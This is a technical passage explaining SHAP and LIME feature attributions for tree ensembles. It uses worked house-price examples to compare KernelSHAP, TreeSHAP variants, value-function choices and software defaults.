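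Consistency rules out an older heuristic for trees, due to Saabas. At each split on the row's path down the tree, the heuristic credits the change in the average prediction to the feature used for the split. In Tree 1, the split on size raises the average from 275 to 350 and the split on age raises it to 400, so size gets 75 and age gets 50. A tree that split on age first could make the same predictions, but size would then get 100 and age 25. Shapley values average the credits from the two orders, so size gets 87.5 and age gets 37.5 in both trees.

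According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem adapts a result by Young (1982). *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric division that satisfies a condition equivalent to consistency. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry as redundant, but their three properties don't imply it. Symmetry is needed to exclude, for example, a rule that always reveals size before age, whatever the model. That rule has all three properties and gives 37.5 to size and 45 to age.

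Even with symmetry restored, the theorem determines how to divide the payoff only after someone has chosen a value function. Lundberg and Lee state it "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of turning a coalition into something the model can process. Each row of the last table is a correct set of Shapley values for some choice of background data. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about SHAP methods in general, which all aim for a Shapley division but differ in their value functions, approximations and the assumptions under which they are exact.

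### KernelSHAP

With thirty features, Shapley's formula requires the values of more than a billion coalitions, and each value is an average over background rows. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, works for any model and estimates all the attributions at once from a sample of coalitions.

Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate whose inputs are zeros and ones. Here a 1 means that the feature is known. The attributions are the coefficients that minimise

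$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight μ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the surrogate must equal the baseline when no features are known and the prediction when all features are known.

In the house forest, the two remaining coalitions have equal weight. The attributions must sum to 82.5 while staying as close as possible to 37.5 for size and 32.5 for age. Those numbers sum to only 70, so the regression adds 6.25 to each, which gives the Shapley values. The surrogate is still 6.25 too high when only one feature is known, but it matches the forest on the explained row, where LIME's surrogate is wrong.

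The regression works for any number of features, as the difference between two attributions shows. In Shapley's formula, the coalitions that contain both features or neither cancel out of the difference φ_i − φ_j. This leaves a weighted sum over coalitions with i but not j, minus a weighted sum over coalitions with j but not i, with weights proportional to μ(S). Solving the regression gives the same difference. Since the constraints also fix the total, the two sets of attributions must be identical.

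LIME's weights fall steadily as more indicators change from 1 to 0. The Shapley kernel instead gives the most weight to coalitions with nearly all features missing or nearly all known. For a model with thirty features, if KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to the kernel, about 26% of them have exactly one feature known or exactly one missing.

### Where the sampling error comes from

A model with two features does not require sampling, but sampling its coalitions shows how the error arises. Suppose a program draws ten times from the two coalitions in which only one feature is known, and seven of the draws happen to be "size known". The regression then gives too much weight to that coalition's value and returns 41.25 for both features. These still add up to 82.5 because the constraint requires it.

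The error arises because the linear surrogate can't fit interactions between features, so the estimate depends on which coalitions are sampled. If the features didn't interact, the surrogate would match every coalition's value exactly, and the choice of sample wouldn't matter. LIME's sampling noise has the same cause.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this error over 250 runs on one prediction from census income data. Nearly all of it was random variation between runs rather than bias. They also derived a version that is provably unbiased, but it varied much more, so they recommend the original. They proved that the unbiased version's error falls with sample size at the same rate as LIME's noise. Their method also estimates the uncertainty during the run, so a program can stop when the attributions are precise enough.

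Their simplest improvement is paired sampling, in which the program uses each coalition it draws together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In the house forest, a single pair gives exactly 43.75 and 38.75, because size and age then have equal weight. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in *Shapley Values* (2025) that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever features interact only in pairs. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extended the result to all models, showing that pairing gives the same estimates as a surrogate with a term for every pair of features, without having to fit those terms. The remaining error comes from interactions among three or more features. The PolySHAP method can include terms for some of these interactions, which improved the estimates in the paper's experiments but requires more samples than terms.

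Another improvement changes which coalitions the program draws. Leverage SHAP makes every coalition size equally likely, so with thirty features only about 7% of the draws have one feature known or one missing. Fumagalli and colleagues report that this usually works better than sampling by the kernel. The theory is less clear. *Adalina* (2026) gives upper bounds on the number of coalitions that unbiased KernelSHAP needs for a given error. The bounds grow as d log d under both sampling schemes, but the constant is nine times larger for leverage sampling. For the ordinary regression versions, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves a guarantee that requires on the order of d log² d samples with leverage sampling and d log⁴ d with kernel sampling. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show how large the error is for a particular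 forest.

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) replace the linear surrogate with boosted trees. Their Tree MSR method fits the trees to the sampled coalition values, calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, and corrects them using the trees' errors on sampled coalitions. In tests on eight data sets, their methods had up to 6.5 times less error than KernelSHAP and up to 3.4 times less than Leverage SHAP. But Tree MSR did worse than KernelSHAP when there were few samples, because the trees had too little data to learn the value function.

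Users also need to know how uncertain an estimate is. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) presents a method that avoids drawing the same coalition twice and estimates each attribution's standard deviation by bootstrap, resampling the coalitions already drawn. This standard deviation doesn't include uncertainty about the background data. With 100 background rows, drawing more coalitions only brings the attributions closer to the Shapley values for those 100 rows.

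### TreeSHAP

For a forest, Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP method uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling coalitions. It is also far faster. They estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise explanations for their kidney disease data, which had 333 features.

Its basic version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, finds the value of a coalition by walking down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the explained row takes. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by its share of the training rows. Suppose equal numbers of training rows took each branch in Tree 1, and the only known feature is age, which is "new". The split on size leads to 200 for small houses and 400 for large ones, so the value is 300. Size and age are independent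 in this example, so this method gives the same values as interventional SHAP, but the two may differ when features are correlated.

Doing this for every coalition would take time proportional to TLd2^d for T trees with L leaves each. TreeSHAP gets the same result from one pass through each tree, because a leaf's contribution to v(S) is the leaf's prediction times one factor for each feature on the path to it. If feature j is missing, its factor is z_j, the share of training rows that stay on the path at j's splits. If feature j is known, its factor is o_j, which is 1 when the explained row stays on the path at those splits and 0 when it doesn't. Features that are not on the path don't affect the leaf's contribution.

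Shapley's weights depend only on how many features a coalition contains, so the algorithm can group coalitions by size. For each leaf it needs only the coefficients of

$$\prod_{j \text{ on path}} (z_j + o_j\,y)$$

The coefficient of y^k is the sum over all coalitions of k path features. If no path has more than D splits, there are at most D + 1 coefficients, regardless of how many coalitions are summed.

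At each split on the way down, the algorithm adds a factor to the product, which takes up to D steps. At the leaf, it removes each feature's factor in turn to find what the other features contribute without it. There are up to D features to remove, and each removal takes up to D steps, so the time is proportional to D² per leaf, or O(TLD²) for the forest. With d = 30 features and trees of depth D = 10, d2^d is about 32 billion and D² is 100.

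Tree 1 has three leaves, which contribute as follows to the explanation of the large, new house.

| Leaf | Prediction | Size | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, new | 400 | +150 | +150 |
| large, old | 300 | +37.5 | −112.5 |
| small | 200 | −100 | 0 |
| total | | 87.5 | 37.5 |

The leaf for large, old houses raises the attribution of size, because knowing that the house is large makes this leaf more likely until age is also known. Learning that the house is new then rules the leaf out, which is why age has a large negative attribution.

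Tree 2's attributions are 0 for size and 40 for age. Averaging the two trees' attributions gives 43.75 for size and 38.75 for age, which are the forest's attributions. This holds for every forest, because the value function of an average of trees is the average of their value functions, and Shapley's formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. It doesn't hold for nonlinear transformations of the output. If a forest predicts the logarithm of a price, its attributions are in log units, and Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to convert them exactly.

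The interventional version uses a different shortcut. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first detailed proof that it works. The algorithm compares the explained row with one background row at a time, using mixtures that take some features from one row and the rest from the other. Among the features on which the two rows take different branches, at most one combination leads to a given leaf. So a feature changes whether the mixture reaches that leaf in only one coalition, and the sum over exponentially many coalitions shrinks to one term. The total time is O(TRL) for R background rows.

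### Faster algorithms for trees

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the dependence on depth, which matters for random forests because their trees are usually deep. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, compare the main algorithms for path-dependent SHAP:

| Algorithm | Time per explained row | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP (2019) | TLD² | slow on deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 (2022) | TLD | preparation time exponential in depth |
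| Linear TreeSHAP (2022) | TLD | rounding errors can grow very large |
| TreeGrad-Shap (2026) | TLD | still depends on depth |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP (2026) | TL in practice | relies on a numerical approximation for very long paths |

Linear TreeSHAP is exact in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that Linear TreeSHAP's numerical error could be 10^15 times that of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap. They attribute this to a matrix in the calculation that greatly magnifies rounding errors.

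TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoid that matrix by rewriting the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p. The average effect of revealing size is then 37.5(1 − p) + 50p, and averaging this over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 43.75. For a tree, this effect is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points, which gives an exact result for paths with up to sixteen different features. On longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found that the error was no larger than ordinary rounding error. Across 12 benchmarks with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. XGBoost has adopted the CPU code.

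*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speed-ups of 15 to 30 times over the standard SHAP package on text classifiers with trees up to 100 splits deep. The benchmark checks numerical accuracy only by testing whether the attributions add up to the right total.

Interventional SHAP has also become much faster. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) turn each leaf into a logical condition on which features are known. Their program, WOODELF, groups rows that make the same decisions on the way to a leaf, so it doesn't need to compare every explained row with every background row. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on a CPU, while the fastest earlier method on any hardware took 44 minutes. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the approach to deep trees.

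### Exact answers to different questions

These algorithms compute SHAP values for a forest with no sampling error and almost no rounding error. The user still has to choose a value function, and different choices can give different explanations that each satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. For example, if the background data contains only new houses, the baseline is 310, and an exact algorithm attributes 50 to size and nothing to newness, instead of 43.75 and 38.75.

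The developers of exact algorithms disagree about which value function to use. Nadel and Wettenstein describe averaging over background data as the most accurate option. Li and colleagues instead use the number of training rows in each branch. They cite arguments that averaging over background data runs the model on unrealistic rows and makes explanations easier to manipulate.

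## What does SHAP put in place of a missing feature?

A forest can't price a house whose age is blank. To find the value of a coalition, SHAP fills in the missing features and averages the predictions, and the value function determines how. The choice of value function made no difference when the four kinds of house were equally common, because size and age were independent. In most real tables, features are correlated, and the choice can determine which feature gets the most credit. Sarpong and Commey say this modelling choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

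### Three value functions

Write x_S for the known values of the explained row, X for a random row and S̄ for the set of missing features. Interventional SHAP keeps the known values and takes the missing ones from background rows:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

All the missing values come from the same background row, so correlations among them survive. Only their correlations with the known features are lost. Conditional SHAP averages over rows that match the known values:

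$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Path-dependent TreeSHAP instead averages the branches at each split on a missing feature, using the training counts stored in the tree.

Suppose large houses tend to be newer. Half of all houses are large, 80% of the large ones are new, and 80% of the small ones are old. Tree 1 alone predicts 400 for a large, new house, 300 for a large, old one and 200 for any small one. Its average prediction is 0.4 × 400 + 0.1 × 300 + 0.5 × 200 = 290. The prediction for the large, new house is 110 above this average, and that is the gap to explain.

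The value is 290 when nothing is known and 400 when both features are known, whatever the rule. The rules differ in the two values between:

- **Only size is known.** Interventional SHAP draws the age from all houses, half of which are new, and gets 350. Conditional SHAP draws it from large houses, 80% of which are new, and gets 380.
- **Only age is known.** Interventional SHAP draws the size from all houses and gets 300. Conditional SHAP draws it from new houses, 80% of which are large, and gets 360.

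Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives a mixture of conditional and interventional values. Tree 1 splits on size first. If only size is known, the algorithm follows the branch for large houses, where 80% of the training rows are new houses, and gets the conditional value of 380. If only age is known, it averages the two branches of the first split equally, because each received half the training rows, and gets the interventional value of 300. A tree that computes the same function but splits on age first gives the interventional value of 350 for size and the conditional value of 360 for age.

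The attributions follow by averaging over the two orders, as before. For interventional SHAP,

$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \frac{(350 - 290) + (400 - 300)}{2} = 80 \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{(300 - 290) + (400 - 350)}{2} = 30$$

| Value function | Value, size known | Value, age known | Size | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interventional | 350 | 300 | 80 | 30 |
| conditional | 380 | 360 | 65 | 45 |
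| path-dependent, size split first | 380 | 300 | 95 | 15 |
| path-dependent, age split first | 350 | 360 | 50 | 60 |

All four pairs sum to 110, so a check of local accuracy can't distinguish between them. But age's attribution ranges from 15 to 60, and in the last row it is larger than size's.

### How much background data is enough?

The background data determines both the baseline and the attributions of interventional SHAP. In Tree 1, size gets 0 when the large, new house is compared with a large house of either age, 200 when it is compared with a small, new one, and 150 when it is compared with a small, old one. Across the background data, these values average 80, with a standard deviation of about 81. The attribution of 80 would have a standard error of about 8 with 100 random background rows and about 2.6 with 1,000.

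The SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows and notes that running time grows in proportion to their number. Supplying more than 100 may not help. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) states that the library's interventional estimates use at most 100 background rows, citing a report on the project's issue tracker. Users who supply more may want to check how many the explainer has kept.

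### Credit for an unused feature

Tree 2 predicts 320 for new houses and 240 for old ones, and never uses size. On the correlated data its average prediction is 280, so the large, new house is 40 above average. Interventional SHAP attributes all 40 to age. For conditional SHAP, learning that the house is large makes it more likely to be new, which raises the expected prediction to 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 240 = 304. The attributions are

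$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \frac{(304 - 280) + (320 - 320)}{2} = 12 \qquad \phi_{\text{age}} = \frac{(320 - 280) + (320 - 304)}{2} = 28$$

Size gets 12 although changing it would never change the prediction. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, this doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, under which a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the value function, not the model, and size adds 24 to the conditional value function when age is unknown.

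The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey records of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index an attribution of zero, but conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the attributions of the other features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model to diabetes data. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

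Researchers disagree about whether conditional SHAP is wrong to give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a fairness audit that requires a model to ignore some feature. Even if the model does ignore it, a nonzero attribution could lead the auditor to conclude that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see a use for the same behaviour. If a lender removes a sensitive feature from its model but other features still stand in for it, conditional SHAP could reveal this, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could too. For either purpose, the auditor needs to know which value function produced the attribution, because the 12 for size is evidence that size is correlated with other features, not that Tree 2 uses it.

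### The case for realistic rows

The main argument for conditional SHAP is that interventional SHAP runs the model on rows that could not occur. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that treating features as independent may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extend KernelSHAP to dependent features to approximate the conditional values more closely.

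Unrealistic rows matter most for flexible models, because their predictions outside the data can be almost arbitrary. Suppose 40% of houses are large and new, 10% are large and old, 50% are small and old, and none are small and new. Tree 1 fits these houses, and so does another tree that predicts 400 for every new house and splits only the old ones by size. Their predictions differ only for small, new houses, where Tree 1 predicts 200 and the other tree predicts 400. For the large, new house, interventional SHAP gives size 75 and age 35 in Tree 1, but size 25 and age 85 in the other tree. Conditional SHAP gives size 45 and age 65 in both.

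*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which nearly every substituted row is impossible. If a table contains two features and their product, replacing the product with a value from another row almost always leaves a number that doesn't match the two features. The paper also describes an attack that exploits such rows. The attack's designers built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial rows KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

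It is less clear that the attributions for the two trees are wrong, because the trees are different functions and interventional SHAP reports a real difference between them. Liu and colleagues say that a model's behavior outside its training data can be of interest. A developer who expects builders to start putting up small, new houses would want to know what the model predicts for them. A seller with a large house may not, and the two attributions don't show how much they depend on predictions for houses that don't exist.

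### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP with a causal argument. They separate the real features of a house from the inputs typed into the program. The real features may influence one another in ways nobody understands. But the program's inputs cause its output, and nothing else does. To measure the effect of one input, we should set it by hand and leave the others alone. Setting size to "large" in the program doesn't make the house newer, so the age should come from its usual distribution. In causal notation,

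$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where Y is the program's output and *do* marks a value set by intervention. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. No knowledge of the housing market is needed to calculate it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used independent sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve it, including the method of Aas and colleagues, are conceptually flawed.

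Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared both versions on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Interventional SHAP came much closer, but for a linear model that formula equals the interventional SHAP value, so the comparison assumes its conclusion. Aas and colleagues make the opposite assumption when they measure accuracy against the conditional Shapley values, which they call the true ones. Experiments of this kind can show how well a program computes its target, but not which target to choose.

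### What conditional SHAP costs

Conditional SHAP needs a different conditional distribution for every coalition, and these are almost never known, so a program has to model how the features depend on one another. Aas and colleagues offer several ways to do this, such as assuming a multivariate normal distribution or giving more weight to training rows that resemble the one being explained. The weighting requires a setting much like LIME's bandwidth. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models instead. With any of these methods, the attributions depend on a second model as well as the forest, and the second model's errors look like properties of the forest.

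Using the training rows directly avoids a second model but can fail completely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a row whose feature values are all unique, which is common when features are continuous. If no other house has a floor area of exactly 163.4 square metres, knowing the area leaves only the explained house in the average, and the same is true of every other feature. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets the entire gap, so all features get equal attributions. With thirty features and a gap of 110, each would get about 3.7, regardless of the model. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions changed with how close a value had to be to count, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose that distance.

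Kumar and colleagues found another difficulty, which remains even when the distribution is known. Suppose the table has a second column that repeats each house's size in different units. The model never reads it. For Tree 1, conditional SHAP now divides the 110 among three features. Age adds 70 when it comes first and 20 once either size column is known, and it comes first in a third of the orders. Its attribution is

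$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 70 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 20 = 36.7$$

instead of 45. Each size column also gets 36.7, so size in total has risen from 65 to 73.3. An analyst could thus make age look less important by adding a useless column. Interventional SHAP would still give 80, 30 and zero for the copy.

One response, discussed by Kumar and colleagues, is to use causal knowledge through asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the second column is known to be derived from the first, it gets nothing, and size gets the whole 73.3. Age still gets 36.7, because it comes first in one of the three remaining orders. The original 65 and 45 would return only if the orders were weighted so that age came first half the time. This method gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom, and its results are sensitive to how much causal knowledge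 the analyst supplies.

Kumar and colleagues find a problem with both options, since one requires extra modelling and the other relies on predictions outside the data. They see this as a reason to avoid Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which avoids the averaging by taking missing values from one chosen reference row. A feature the model doesn't use always gets zero, and the user doesn't have to estimate a distribution. With a small, old house as the reference, Tree 1's large, new house gets 150 for size and 50 for age. Rows that mix values from the explained row and the reference row can still be unrealistic, but the user can list them. In this example, they are a large, old house and a small, new one.

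### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues reply that neither value function is right in general. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and say an analyst should choose between them according to the question. The two methods differ more as features become more correlated. For their linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with standardised features that all equal 1, interventional SHAP gives the features 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, conditional SHAP gives them 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so their attributions get closer as ρ rises and both equal 2.5 when ρ = 1.

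They tested each approach on a task meant to suit it. To test explanations of the model, they used loan data and a logistic regression that predicted default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen because the log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change produced by setting it to its average. The experiment still illustrates well what the attributions mean, and an applicant who wants to know how the bank's model would respond needs them.

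For the case where the goal is to learn about the data, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional ones, because credit spread to relevant genes the lasso had dropped. Credit would also spread to irrelevant genes correlated with relevant ones. Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and found that the model itself spread the credit. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to choose a suitable model than to change how SHAP explains an unsuitable one.

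Even with this distinction, researchers disagree about which version to use. Liu and colleagues side with Janzing and colleagues and use only the interventional version, even to explain the relationship in the data. They acknowledge that doing so requires independent features or further assumptions, because a model's predictions may be wrong for feature combinations absent from its training data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard and does not pursue the interventional one. Other researchers seek a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the interventional calculation to the region where the data lies, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each attribution into a part for the model and a part for the dependence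 between features.

Interventional SHAP is the better choice for explaining what the forest does with the large, new house. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. Conditional SHAP also answers a reasonable question, but one that is as much about houses as about the forest.

### When the answer depends on how the tree is stored

Path-dependent TreeSHAP is harder to defend on either ground. The two versions of Tree 1 make the same prediction for every house, yet the method gives SHAP values of 95 and 15 for one version and 50 and 60 for the other. Interventional and conditional SHAP depend only on the model's predictions, so each gives the same values for both versions.

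Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, built an example to show that this could happen in practice. Their two trees compute the same function of two features but split on them in opposite orders. They chose the data so that either first split was almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so a small change in the sample could decide which tree a program grows. For at least 27% of the data points, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked the two features one way for one tree and the opposite way for the other.

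Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent value function estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional value function, however large the training set. Liu and colleagues similarly prove that when features are correlated, the attributions may never converge to the interventional ones. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked what distribution the algorithm assumes, its author Scott Lundberg answered that it is the one "generated by the tree". That is accurate, but most users don't have such a distribution in mind.

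A forest averages over many trees, which can reduce the effect. If half the trees stored Tree 1's function with size first and half with age first, the attributions would be 72.5 and 37.5, midway between the interventional and conditional answers. But the share of trees with each order depends on the training procedure, so a user can't assume the attributions will fall midway.

Path-dependent SHAP can give credit to a feature that doesn't affect a forest's predictions. This normally doesn't happen because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees store no counts for features they never split on. Size therefore gets zero in Tree 2. But random forests usually choose each split from a random subset of features. If size were the only candidate at the top of Tree 2, the tree might split on it and then split both branches by age. Its predictions would still depend only on age, but size would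 get 12, the same as under conditional SHAP.

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, FastPD. It first sends the background rows through the tree and records how many would reach each leaf if the splits on a given set of features were ignored. It then looks up these counts for each row it explains, so it can use a large background without comparing every explained row with every background row. The results converge to the interventional attributions. But the number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature in a tree, which limits the method to trees of moderate depth.

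Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) follow the tree more closely in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*. They object that existing methods give credit to features that played no part in the decision. Tree 1 never splits on age for a small house, but interventional SHAP still gives age +5 for a small, new house, because newness raises the expected price while the size is unknown. Their method, Eject, stops at the first split on a missing feature and returns the average price of the training rows that reached it. A feature that isn't used on the row's path through the tree therefore always gets zero.

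Eject depends even more on the order of the splits. For the large, new house, it stops at the top of Tree 1 when size is missing and returns 290. If only size is known, it returns 380. The attributions are 100 for size and 10 for age. If the tree splits on age first, they are 20 for size and 90 for age. Filom and colleagues also give an example in which Eject treats equivalent trees differently. Someone debugging the individual trees might accept this, since the order of the splits is part of what they want to understand, but someone asking why the forest predicted a price probably wouldn't.

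Campbell and colleagues tested Eject on a breast cancer forest of 10,000 trees, among other models. Path-dependent TreeSHAP often attributed as much to features off the decision path as to the average feature. Eject gave them zero by design, so the experiment shows how much the methods differ but not which is better. Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP differed much less from each other than from Eject. But Liu and colleagues found substantial differences between the two in simulations, so how much the choice matters evidently varies with the data.

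### What the software does by default

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues made the path-dependent method the default in their tree explainer and offered independent sampling as an option. The library later switched its default to interventional, and its documentation now cites Janzing and colleagues for the causal reasoning. Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto", which uses interventional SHAP if the user supplies background data and path-dependent TreeSHAP if not. The explainer doesn't offer conditional SHAP.

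A user who passes only the forest to the explainer therefore gets the path-dependent numbers. For Tree 1 these are 95 and 15, and adding the training data as a second argument changes them to 80 and 30. The documentation describes the path-dependent option as using the training counts to represent the background distribution, which could wrongly suggest that both options always give the same numbers.

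Other software has different defaults. The tree explainer in shapiq, a library for Shapley values and interactions, is path-dependent unless the user selects the interventional mode and supplies a reference data set. Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, also use the path-dependent version. Two analysts who run SHAP on the same model in different software, both with default settings, can therefore get different attributions even if neither program has a bug.

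## Where do SHAP and LIME agree, and why do they differ?

For the large, new house, LIME attributes 79.1 to size and 69.1 to age, while SHAP attributes 43.75 and 38.75. Both attribute slightly more to size than to age, but LIME's numbers are nearly twice as large. Most of this gap arises because LIME compares large houses with small ones, while SHAP compares the house with the background data. Half of the houses in that data are also large, so on average SHAP measures only half the difference between large and small houses.

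### The same regression with different settings

Both methods use weighted least squares to fit a surrogate of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i$$

where each z′_i is 0 or 1. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's own settings as heuristic, in contrast to the Shapley kernel. Their theorem about that kernel assumes that both methods turn zeros and ones into rows in the same way, which LIME's default for tables doesn't do. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore name the bins as a difference alongside the weights. The sampling differs too.

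| | LIME (default for tables) | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| A one means | a value from the explained row's bin | the explained row's exact value |
| A zero means | a value from another bin | a value from the background data |
| Source of the values | a separate draw for each feature | one background row for all missing features |
| Weights | fall with every extra zero | highest for nearly all zeros or nearly all ones |
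| Surrogate at the explained row | can miss the prediction | must equal the prediction |

Halving LIME's attributions for the large, new house gives 39.6 and 34.6, both still about 4 below SHAP's. The remaining gap comes from the interaction between size and age. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanation methods by how much of an interaction they credit to each feature. For size in the house forest, a "pure" effect includes none of the interaction (37.5), a Shapley value includes an equal share (43.75), and a "full" effect includes all of it (50).

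*GRANITE* doesn't cover LIME, but the bandwidth determines where LIME falls on this scale. A very large bandwidth gives size 75, twice the pure effect, and a very small one gives nearly 100, twice the full effect. At ν² = 0.455, LIME's attributions are exactly twice SHAP's for both features, but choosing that bandwidth requires already knowing the SHAP values.

The default bandwidth makes LIME count much less of an interaction when there are many features. Herbinger and colleagues use the model

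$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally often −1 and 1. The pure effect of x₁ is zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel. SHAP credits x₁ with half of the product term. If w is the weight LIME gives to a sample with one mismatched feature, LIME credits x₁ with a fraction (1 − w)/(1 + w) of the term, leaving aside the effect of binning. At the software's default bandwidth this is 11% with four features, and it would be 1.5% with thirty. A feature that matters only through an interaction of this kind can therefore get a large SHAP attribution and almost nothing from LIME.

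### Models on which they must agree

Apart from sampling noise, LIME and interventional SHAP both give zero to a feature the model doesn't use. Both fill in a feature's value without regard to the known features, so an unused feature gets no credit for being correlated with a used one. Conditional SHAP doesn't have this guarantee, which is why it gave size a value of 12 in Tree 2.

They also agree, up to a multiplier, on linear models, where each attribution is the feature's coefficient times a difference. For SHAP, the difference is the feature's value minus its mean, and for LIME, it is the mean of the bin containing the row's value minus the average of the other bins' means.

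Garreau and von Luxburg prove a similar result for every additive model, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. LIME's coefficient for a feature then depends only on that feature's own term, and the same holds for interventional SHAP. Any disagreement between the two methods therefore comes from the bins and the difference in scale, not from correlations or interactions, but it can still be large enough to reverse a ranking of the features.

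### A rank reversal in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts a price as 100x₁ + 120x₂, and both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The row to explain has x₁ = 0.99 and x₂ = 0.76. The model predicts 190.2 for this row, compared with an average prediction of 110.

Interventional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1 = 100 \times (0.99 - 0.5) = 49 \qquad \phi_2 = 120 \times (0.76 - 0.5) = 31.2$$

With quartile bins, both values fall in the top bin, which runs from 0.75 to 1 and has a mean of 0.875. The means of the other three bins average 0.375. LIME therefore gives

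$$\beta_1 = 100 \times (0.875 - 0.375) = 50 \qquad \beta_2 = 120 \times (0.875 - 0.375) = 60$$

SHAP ranks x₁ first and LIME ranks x₂ first, though both calculations are correct. SHAP's 49 for x₁ is how much this row's prediction rises because x₁ is 0.99 instead of its average. LIME's 50 for x₁ is how much higher the model's predictions are, on average, when x₁ is in its top quarter than when it isn't. Since x₁ is near the top of its bin and x₂ near the bottom, x₁ is the more unusual of the two, but only SHAP's values reflect this.

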